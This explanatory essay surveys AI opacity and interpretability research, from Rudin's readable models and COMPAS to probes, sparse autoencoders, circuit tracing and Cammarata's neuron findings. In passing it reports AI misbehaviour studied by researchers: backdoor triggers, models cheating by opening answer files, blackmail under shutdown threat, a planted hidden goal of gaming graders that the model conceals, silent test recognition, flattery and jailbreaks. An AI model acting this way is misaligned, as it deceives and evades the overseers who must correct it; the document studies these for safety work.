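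A linear model that multiplies 5,000 facts about a loan applicant by 5,000 weights and adds up the results is algorithmically transparent, because its training is well understood. But nobody can hold 5,000 terms in mind, or say what many of them mean if engineers built the inputs by combining and rescaling raw data. Even the weight on a plain input can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes age and weakened immunity. He concludes that a huge linear model or rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

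In one sense, everyone knows the linear model's mechanism exactly, since it only multiplies and adds. But the builders of a frontier model can also recompute its every step, and nobody counts that as understanding. To provide understanding, an exact description must also be short enough, and in familiar enough terms, for someone to use. By this standard, the addition network is better understood than the 5,000-term loan model, and mechanistic understanding is a matter of degree.

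With some drugs, by contrast, we can predict the effects well without knowing the mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Chemists know how to make both drugs, and clinical trials provide the evidence for predicting their effects. Defenders of opaque medical AI emphasise such cases. *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarises the ethicist Alex London's argument that patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor knows precisely how or why.

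*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) calls the drug analogy misguided because medicine already demands different levels of understanding for different tools, and it recommends deciding case by case. There is also a more specific reason for caution. A drug trial predicts well because its patients resemble the people who will take the drug, and because a pill can't act differently in a trial. A model that reads scans from one type of machine may come close to meeting those conditions, but a language model that answers whatever millions of people type does not, and Hubinger's experiment shows that such a model can have a trigger that testing misses. The analogy therefore supports relying on narrow, well-tested systems without knowing their mechanism, but gives much less support for relying on general ones.

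Human colleagues are also opaque. Nobody can trace a colleague's decision through her brain, and Lipton observes that people have none of his three kinds of transparency. The process that produces people's explanations may also be separate from the one that produced their decisions. People trust colleagues anyway, partly because they know their record and partly because, being human too, they can guess how a colleague will react to something new. Nobody has shown that people can make such guesses about a neural network from their own case. But researchers can record every activation in a network and rerun the same input with one number changed, which no neuroscientist can do with a person. A colleague can also listen to an objection and change her mind, and her employer can hold her responsible for the result. Neither depends much on knowing how she works, and the lack of both is a large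 part of what people object to in automated decisions.

### Opacity as a harm and opacity as concealment

People call neural networks "opaque" to make two different complaints. One is that nobody can contest or correct a decision that nobody can explain, and that this wrongs the person concerned even if the decision was right. The other is that opacity conceals other faults, such as bias, a foolish shortcut or a hidden goal.

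American courts provide a clear example of opacity as a harm in itself. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes COMPAS, a commercial product that scores how likely defendants are to commit further crimes. Judges consult these scores in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information about each person, so if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the scores rest on at least one mistake. According to Rudin, such errors have sometimes decided who got bail. A defendant who cannot see the calculation cannot find the error. Lipton argues that an explanation is useful to such a defendant only if its claims could turn out to be false and there is some way to change the decision when they do.

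COMPAS is opaque mainly because its maker keeps it secret. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks it would be readable if the company published it. A court could end this secrecy by ordering the company to publish, but no court order would make a large neural network readable.

Lipton's example of opacity concealing a flaw is a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others. They did die less often in the data, but only because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld the treatment that kept them alive. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that relied on signs of disease but also on the word "portable", printed on images from a mobile machine. Both models looked accurate on the data at hand.

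Imagining a model that is never wrong helps separate the complaints. There is then nothing to conceal, but a refused borrower still cannot tell what to change or check whether the bank used the right facts about her. London's argument about patients is strongest here, since many people would happily accept an unexplained diagnosis that was always right. It is weaker for loans and bail. A patient and a doctor want the same outcome, while a borrower and a bank may not, so the borrower has more reason to want an explanation.

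The two complaints also call for different remedies. An auditor looking for hidden faults could use an account like the one Nanda and colleagues gave for addition, though good testing is sometimes enough. A borrower who has been refused a loan needs a reason in ordinary terms that applies to her own case, which a list of circuits would not give her. Mechanistic interpretability therefore mostly addresses concealment, the complaint shared by people who worry about AGI and people who worry about biased software.

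### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin's proposal addresses both complaints. She argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models that anyone can read from the start, instead of building opaque models and then explaining them. She calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS did no better than a model with three rules. That model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

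She claims this only for structured data, the sort that fits in a table with meaningful columns. With such data, she says, complicated methods rarely beat simple ones by much, and a readable model lets people spot errors in the data and improve it. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by 1% at most. Understanding the results and reworking the data helped much more.

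Rudin's other main argument is against explaining an opaque model afterwards, usually by fitting a simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10% of cases, and nobody knows in advance which ones those are. ProPublica's journalists built an imitation of COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race except through age and criminal record, which are correlated with it.

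She proposes that the law forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder alternative would make companies report how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task.

Much of the important data, however, is not tabular. *Tackling COVID-19 through Responsible AI Innovation* (2020) argues that some of the most valuable medical uses of AI, such as reading scans, depend on opaque models that process very complex data. Rudin answers that designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, and says she has yet to meet a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she wrote with colleagues, repeats that there is no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but accepts that very small models almost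 always lose some accuracy. If a hospital does face such a loss, patients may die as a result. Some ethicists have therefore called a preference for explainable medical AI a "lethal prejudice", but Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reject that charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (2022).

Her argument against added explanations has also drawn criticism. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that they only approximate the model, but maintains that even approximations can make doctors working with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. That seems right for a doctor, who sees many patients and can weigh a rough guide against other evidence. An approximation is less useful to a defendant, who has one case and needs to know whether the explanation is true of it.

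Rudin's rule would not affect most of the AI in the news, because no list of rules can summarise a contract or write software. It would apply if a bank or a parole board used a language model to judge people from a form with a dozen fields. Her evidence is strongest for such decisions, so the burden of proof there should be on whoever wants the opaque model. The milder proposal would take little effort, and it would replace a general argument about trade-offs with a figure for the trade-off in each use.

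## Methods for reading a network's internals

Where no readable model works well enough, as with language, researchers have to study the network itself, starting with its activations. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, several thousand long in a large model. Each layer computes new values from the list and adds them to it, and the end of the network turns the result into a prediction of the next token. Much of what the layers add comes from neurons, each of which adds a fixed pattern of numbers in proportion to how strongly it fires. Researchers call the list at one layer an activation vector and write it as x.

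### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that answers one question about an activation vector, such as whether the text is about cats. The researcher gathers texts, labels each one, records the vector x that each produces at a chosen layer, and fits the formula

p = σ(w·x + b)

Here w·x is the sum of the numbers in x, each multiplied by its weight, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts w·x + b into a probability. Training adjusts only w and b, not the network.

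Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a lay guide from 2026, describes a three-neuron network whose average activations on texts about cats are [0.8, 0, 0.35]. Suppose that texts about other things average [0.2, 0.5, 0.35]. A quick substitute for training a probe is to subtract the second average from the first, which gives the weights w = [0.6, −0.5, 0]. The third weight is zero because that neuron is equally active on both groups. A new text with activations [0.7, 0.1, 0.9] scores 0.37, and one with [0.3, 0.6, 0.9] scores −0.12. The midpoint between the two groups' average scores is about 0.18, so the probe labels only the first text as being about cats.

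A probe that works on new texts shows that a layer contains the information in a form a simple sum can pick out, but not that the network uses it. For instance, a probe might recover applicants' sex from the activations of a model that ranks job applications. The model may have inferred sex from first names without using it in the ranking. To test this, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by removing the direction w from the activations and checking whether the ranking changes. The researcher may also be wrong about what the probe detects. A "lying" probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in Italy" may detect false statements, or just unusual ones, and miss a lie that sounds natural.

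A failed probe is even weaker evidence. The information may be in another layer or in a form that no weighted sum can extract, or the researcher may have had too few examples.

Probes take little enough compute to run on live traffic. Anthropic already uses them to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user, according to Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (2026). He also describes a more ambitious use, which the interpretability company Goodfire published on 5 November. Its researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open the file. Under ordinary training, the models learned to peek almost every time. The researchers then used a probe to detect cheating during training and penalised the models for it, which by Goodfire's account sharply reduced the habit. They have tested this only on models about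 1/300th the size of the largest ones. A known danger is that training against a detector rewards a model for cheating in ways the detector misses, as well as for not cheating.

### Superposition

A probe can find only the concepts researchers choose to look for. To discover others, they need to split the network's activations into meaningful parts. Neurons are the obvious choice, but for years they seemed unsuitable because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

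Polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The LessWrong post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one theory of why it happens. According to the theory, a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, a particular mixture of activity across many neurons, and these directions overlap.

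Astral Codex Ten's 2023 explainer *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* shows how two neurons could represent five concepts. If neuron A's activation is plotted on one axis and neuron B's on the other, each concept can have its own direction, 72 degrees from the next. A concept's reading is the component of the activation in its direction. If only "dog" is active, at strength 1, then "dog" reads 1, its two neighbours read cos 72° = 0.31, and the other two read cos 144° = −0.81. Ignoring readings under 0.5 correctly leaves only "dog". But if "dog" and "heart", which are two steps apart, are both active at strength 1, each reads only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while "apple", which lies between them, reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The same cutoff would then pick out "apple" and miss the two concepts that are active.

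A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions as long as the concepts seldom occur together, and most seldom do. This works better in larger networks, because a space of several thousand dimensions has room for far more than several thousand directions that barely interfere with one another.

If the theory is right, studying neurons one at a time is a mistake. The network could have overlapped its concepts in many ways that work equally well, so a researcher learns almost nothing from knowing which concepts share a neuron.

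### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network meant to recover the overlapping directions. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input, and "sparse" means it may use only a few of its parts at a time.

1. Record the activation vector x at one layer for a very large number of tokens.
2. Compute a strength for each of n features, f = ReLU(Ex + c), where E is a table of weights, c is a list of constants and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The researcher chooses n, usually many times the length of x.
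3. Rebuild the vector from the features, x̂ = f₁d₁ + … + fₙdₙ + b, where each d is a direction of length 1 and b is a constant vector.
4. Adjust E, c, b and all the directions to make the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₙ) as small as possible.

The first part of the loss is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second part is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researcher sets.

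Two neurons can represent three features. For example, "dogs" could have the direction (1, 0), "boats" (0, 1) and "contracts" (0.6, 0.8), so contracts activate both neurons. Someone studying each neuron separately would conclude that one responds to dogs and contracts and the other to boats and contracts. If a text produces x = (1.2, 1.6), with b = 0 and λ = 0.1, some possible explanations rank by loss as follows.

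| Dogs, boats, contracts | Rebuilt vector | Squared error | Sparsity charge | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.6, 0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0, 1.6, 0 | (0, 1.6) | 1.44 | 0.16 | 1.60 |
| 0, 0, 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0, 0, 1.95 | (1.17, 1.56) | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

A sparse autoencoder can rebuild the activations perfectly with either "dogs" plus "boats" or "contracts" alone, but the loss is lower for "contracts" because it is one feature instead of two. The loss is also slightly lower at a strength of 1.95 than at the true 2, because the reduction in the sparsity penalty is larger than the added reconstruction error. If λ, the weight on the sparsity penalty, rose to 4, the best strength would be zero and the autoencoder would find no features. The features it finds therefore depend partly on the λ its user chose.

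The features come without names, so a person, or more often another language model, reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a label. In 2024 Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on one of its Claude models and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* recounts that when the researchers boosted that feature, Claude brought up the bridge regardless of the subject.

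A clearly labelled feature shows that a recurring pattern exists in the activations, and boosting it shows whether the pattern can change the output. The label is still a guess from examples. Astral Codex Ten reports that by 2024 and 2025, researchers who looked more closely at a feature they had called "God" found that it also fired on vaguely religious or awestruck text, and sometimes on unrelated text. Teams that mapped the same model got different maps. Autoencoders also find readable features in untrained networks with random weights, so readability alone does not prove that a feature reflects something the network learned to do.

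An autoencoder may lack a feature for, say, deception because it has too few features, because its sparsity penalty is too high, or because deception is represented in the part of the activations that it failed to rebuild. That part can be large. OpenAI researchers reported in 2024 that when they ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt by an autoencoder with 16 million features, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. Finding no deception feature therefore tells an auditor very little about whether the model deceives.

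### Circuit tracing

Knowing which features are active does not reveal which of them produced the answer. Anthropic's researchers developed circuit tracing to find out. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

1. Train a substitute for the network's neurons, called a transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the neurons will add to the running list instead of reproducing its own input.
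2. Run one prompt and record which transcoder features are active. Add an error term for whatever the transcoder gets wrong, so that the totals match those of the original model.
3. For each pair of features, calculate how much the earlier one, s, contributes to the later one, t. The contribution is aₛ × vₛₜ, the strength of s multiplied by the weight of its connections to t. Holding the attention patterns fixed makes these contributions add up to t's total input.
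4. Discard the small contributions and draw the rest as a graph leading from the prompt to the answer.
5. Suppress or boost features in the original model and check that the answer changes as the graph predicts.

One of the prompts asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found that Claude went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and when they replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered Sacramento. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 1.8 from a "Texas" feature (strength 2, weight 0.9), 0.9 from a feature for naming capitals (strength 1.5, weight 0.6) and 0.5 from error terms. Then "Texas" supplies 56% of the input, and 16% is unexplained.

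The finding that attracted most attention concerned a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". According to TIME, features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, and the second line led up to that word. The researchers had expected Claude to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. A tester reading only the poem could not have known whether Claude had planned the rhyme or reached it by luck.

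If an intervention confirms a traced path, that is good evidence that these features caused this answer to this prompt. It doesn't show that the model answers similar prompts the same way, or that no second path exists. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even if a graph shows no suspicious step, there may have been one in the error terms or in the selection of which earlier words to attend to, which the method takes as given.

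An experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows why skipping the intervention is risky. When a Claude model was asked the colour of grass, it activated two features that both looked like "green", with similar example texts and promoted words. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect because it concerned the numerical codes that web pages use for green. Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner then assembled ten groups of lookalike features in which only one affected the answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw each feature's top example texts, which researchers usually use to label features. Adding the later features that each one feeds into improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the words each one promotes improved it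 to 0.355.

The same problem arises with more worrying labels, such as "desperation". In a test where it faces being shut down, Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refuses to commit blackmail, and recognises the setup as a test. Several of its features seemed to be about desperation, but only one made it commit blackmail when boosted. A monitor built on one of the other features would flag a model that discussed desperation but might miss one that acted on it.

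### Cammarata's challenge to superposition

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued that the field had moved away from neurons because of a misreading. He was criticising his own work, as he had co-written the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. He now thinks that neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts usually track connected ones, and that researchers can study them directly without first training an autoencoder to untangle them.

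He began with the cat-and-car neuron. He looked again at the images that activated it and noticed a V shape in all of them. The pointed faces of cats and foxes have one, as does a car seen from the front at an angle. Flames and the corner of a pool table also activate the neuron, while rounded shapes suppress it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

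Cammarata also disputes the 2020 paper's main example of superposition, in which the network appeared to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons. He says that nothing later in the network reads out that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second case.

Cammarata's retraining experiment is better evidence than either reinterpretation. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with design changes introduced since then to help deep networks learn, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that smaller networks should mix more concepts together because they have fewer neurons. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts,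 with a single neuron for cars where a larger network had many for particular kinds of car. This is strong evidence against superposition in this network, but weaker evidence about language models, which have to handle vastly more concepts than a network that sorts images into a thousand categories.

For language models, he offers an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He counts a neuron's positive and negative firing separately, as two "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He calls the pattern behind the offshoots recursive generalization. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another seemed to respond to a mix of words starting with "pr", encoded web addresses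 and some Bengali, but decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali produced more "pr" words.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary. He concedes that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as "one thing", and says he included a number only because early reviewers felt lost without one. In 2023 his own project at OpenAI had judged 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, interpretable, and many readers took the two figures as a measure of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that they are not directly comparable. Cammarata's recheck of GPT-2 XL allows a closer comparison. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons. The sampling error is only about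 four points either way, so nearly all the change since 2023 comes from better tools and a looser criterion, though his results do not show how much comes from each.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind and whose work on modular addition is still the standard example of a complete explanation, thinks the essay relies too heavily on its criterion. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Chris Potts considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage.

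Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because identifying a network's parts is far from knowing how it works. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons but 32 billion weights connecting them. Even among the neurons, the unexplained 2–4% comes to between 65,000 and 130,000 poles, which could include something nobody has noticed. Nanda also worries about combinations of neurons. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

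Goodfire published its technical evidence on 10 November, for a different Qwen model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, and the model's error at predicting text rose by only 2.9%. The strong activations therefore account for most of the model's performance, which partly answers the complaint about ignoring weak ones. The researchers then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given only the description, a second model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom has anything to do with the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the second model simulated the neuron token by token where it fired strongly, which reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The paper,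 which Cammarata co-wrote, makes more modest claims than his essay. Most neurons have a single or dominant role, but some are "genuinely polysemantic".

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, have since reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 activates both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks like an arbitrary mixture when judged by the texts that activate it, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although the neurons involved generally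 represent concepts related to the fact.

Older evidence still supports some superposition. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders on the early layers of the same image network and found detectors for curves that no single neuron represented. It also split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. Gong, Lai and colleagues, in *Signal in the Noise* (2026), take a middle position on language models. They find that the same odd combinations of features recur in models with different designs and training, so the overlaps are not random, but people cannot fully make sense of them.

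Arbitrary packing is most likely much rarer than the field assumed in 2023, and rarer among strong activations than weak ones. That makes neurons a reasonable place to start, and studying them directly avoids training an autoencoder and the distortion it introduces. But a description such as "this neuron fires for V shapes" has the same limits as an autoencoder's label. A good description identifies what a neuron responds to, but only an intervention can show how it affects a particular answer. A neuron nobody can describe may be a true mixture, or nobody may have thought of the right description yet. Cammarata had spent thousands of hours on InceptionV1 before he noticed the V shape.

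### Do the methods find anything that simpler ones miss?

In the best-known practical test, in March 2025, Anthropic researchers planted a hidden objective in a language model and asked other teams to find it. They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 quirks of the automatic graders that developers use to reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they rewarded it for exploiting most of these quirks. The model came to exploit the rest as well, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing the graders, and it did not admit to this when asked.

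Four teams then investigated without knowing the objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective using sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and ordinary questioning. The fourth could only chat with the model, and it failed. The exercise showed that auditors with full access can uncover a hidden goal, but not that interpretability was responsible for the success, because the teams with the weights also had the training data, which included the documents about the quirks. A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident, since nobody writes documents describing an accidental one.

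That same month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published discouraging results from a more demanding test, which compared autoencoders with a simpler method. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests. The team trained its detectors on some kinds of request and tested them on others, including attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Ordinary linear probes on the activations were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar kinds. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe that combined about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the autoencoders specially on chat data closed only about half the gap.

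Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations also did worse on the unfamiliar requests, so the autoencoder had thrown away information about harm that the original activations contained. The team found autoencoders useful for spotting flaws in datasets, but stopped making them a priority.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested whether autoencoders help where probes struggle, comparing the two on more than a hundred classification tasks with scarce data, imbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test examples unlike the training ones. The autoencoders did better on some tasks, but adding them to the methods researchers could choose from gave no consistent advantage. These comparisons all involved concepts that people could already name and label, which is where probes are strongest. They leave open whether autoencoders help find things nobody thought to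 label, which was the reason for building them.

In December 2025, Nanda, Lewis Smith and six co-authors announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working on specific problems on the way to safe AGI. The team chooses problems where it has an advantage and measures progress by experiment. Under this approach, a method must work better than the alternatives, but nobody has to fully understand it, and an elegant explanation isn't enough if it improves nothing.

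In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text without any training. The neurons generally did better than searching by keyword or similarity, and usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were more useful for discovery. Comparing each neuron before and after a model's final training helped an auditor find behaviours that the researchers had hidden in the model. Shone and Dunlap also used this comparison to test methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, and found that most appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

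The clearest use in checking a model before release came in 2026, from the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the list of features with a written description. One copy of the language model turns an activation vector into a passage of English, and another copy tries to rebuild the vector from the passage alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, so a description must carry information about the activations to earn the reward.

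During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognised a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers confirmed these cases with independent methods. Models may behave differently under test, and no transcript would have revealed the recognition. In 2025 Potts wrote that he had no success story to point to in safety. This finding is a modest success, since it changes only how much auditors should trust their behavioural tests.

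The same team also repeated the search for a planted objective using AI agents. Agents given the descriptions did better than those without them, and could succeed even without the model's training data. This partly answers the doubt about the 2025 exercise, although the researchers had again planted the objective.

A description that suggests a hidden belief is a lead that needs checking, because training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. A passage can contain the right information but express it in misleading words. If the descriptions never mention deception, that is reassuring only to the extent that the rebuilt vectors are accurate.

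Anthropic's interpretability team has now changed its priorities in the same way as DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand networks completely by breaking them into parts, and that it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gives, which carried less weight in 2025, is that developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write out, and the newest models need to write out less of it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported a similar loss of visibility between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Investigators also want to know why models attacked real systems earlier in the year, and the written record does not always explain this.

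## Whether interpretability work on today's networks helps with AGI

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have steered their interpretability teams towards problems they can help with soon, but many supporters of the field argue that interpretability deserves priority whether the main danger comes from the opaque networks now in use or from AGI. In their view, nobody has to settle that dispute before funding the work.

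1. Opacity causes harm now, or hides it.
2. Methods that researchers develop on today's networks will transfer to much more capable ones.
3. These methods will mature before dangerous systems arrive.

Someone who cares only about present harm can justify interpretability work with the claim about opacity alone, while someone who cares mainly about AGI doesn't need that claim but does need the claims about transfer and timing to both hold. These are separate arguments for the same budget, so either can fail without the other.

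### Where the argument comes from

*Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (Krakovna, 2018) responded to people who said that worries about superintelligence distracted from "real" problems such as interpretability. Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, thought the two kinds of work did not compete for funding or researchers. She believed that donors who paid for research on advanced AI would not otherwise have paid for research on present problems, and that the two topics attracted different people. She thought they did compete for press coverage, and she would have been happy for journalists to stop covering superintelligence altogether. She saw interpretability as important for both present and long-term safety, and wanted more people to study it in current systems while "keeping scalability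 to more advanced future systems in mind".

Chris Olah had a more detailed case, which Evan Hubinger wrote up in 2019 after long exchanges with him. Hubinger warned that the account was his own interpretation, though Olah called it pretty accurate. Olah valued auditing most, in which a developer would inspect a finished network and, if it had learned the wrong thing, train another before anyone used it. To practise, his team at OpenAI worked on a game in which one researcher altered a network, for example so that it classified pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and a colleague had to find the alteration from the internals alone. Next he valued deliberate design, in which engineers would build networks they understood instead of trying many variants and keeping whatever scored best. Researchers could also judge during training how a network reached its answers. Finally, Olah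 hoped people could use a trained network as a "microscope", reading what it had learned about the world without letting it act, though he thought this was unlikely to be competitive.

A list of motives for interpretability research that circulated among safety researchers in 2021 included several besides auditing. Understanding why today's networks work could improve forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Testers cannot try every situation an AGI might meet, so some examination of its internals seemed necessary. Perfect transparency would let developers stop training a model before it finished acquiring a dangerous skill. And if AGI turned out to be harmless by default, the work would still make ordinary narrow systems safer. This last motive is the simplest form of the both-horizons argument, and the list's writer called it much weaker than a direct belief that the research reduces the risk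 of extinction.

Amodei made the case more urgently in 2025. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would show with high probability whether a model tends to lie, seeks power, or has flaws that a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks it into breaking its rules) could exploit. *Whatever the Odds* (2026), by Henry, a computer science undergraduate, explicitly presents interpretability as a hedge. Henry reasons that if the odds of catastrophe are high, interpretability is how people would notice in time, and if the odds are low, it is one way to start finding that out. He writes that the odds should decide how much people spend, but not the direction.

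That is a sound reason to do some interpretability work, but it does not establish priority, because work can be useful on both views without being the best option on either. Someone worried about biased software might rank interpretability below stricter testing, and someone worried about AGI might rank it below international agreements. Krakovna claimed only that it was relevant to both concerns, which is much easier to defend.

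### What opacity costs now

Opacity harms people today, as the case of the refused borrower shows, but it is less clear that interpretability research reduces that harm. The best-known test is GPT-4o's flattery. Potts counts it against his own field because interpretability played no known part in the fix. Eric Ho of Goodfire draws the opposite lesson in *On Optimism for Interpretability*. OpenAI's expert testers had said before release that the model felt "off", and Ho writes that with good tools the company might have traced that impression to a concrete change in the model and understood it before shipping.

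Ho is guessing about tools that OpenAI did not have. He also overlooks a simpler lesson, that OpenAI released the model despite a warning from its testers. A feature with a readable label might have made the warning more persuasive, or the company might have overruled that too. Goodfire sells interpretability, so Ho has a commercial reason to read the incident as he does.

Jailbreaks are a fairer test, since developers don't know about one until someone finds it. Amodei hopes that researchers who could see inside a model might block all jailbreaks systematically. So far, though, people have made faster progress on jailbreaks without looking inside models. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) points to a paper from that year whose attacks worked against leading models without interpreting their internals. He suspects the safety community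 would have been thrilled if an interpretability team had done the same.

Segerie, who teaches courses on AI safety, also repeated the observation in 2023 that no interpretability method was publicly known to be running in a leading commercial model. The safety filter in Stable Diffusion, an image generator, only measured how close each picture was to a list of banned concepts. Anthropic now runs probes on live traffic, but a probe is about the simplest tool in the field, and using one doesn't require understanding a network's circuits. Present harms therefore justify probing and careful auditing, but they do much less to justify trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The case for that work has to rest on future harms.

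### Whether the methods will transfer

The field has already been through two changes of subject, and they give some idea of how well its methods travel.

Olah's early work was on image networks. Amodei recalls that when Anthropic's founders turned to language models in 2021, they again found a few neurons with clear meanings, and some simple mechanisms for copying text and continuing patterns. But superposition "blocked progress for a while", until sparse autoencoders allowed it to resume. Even so, the some 30 million features Anthropic has mapped in a mid-sized Claude model may be 3% of the total or less, if Amodei is right that even a small model could hold a billion concepts.

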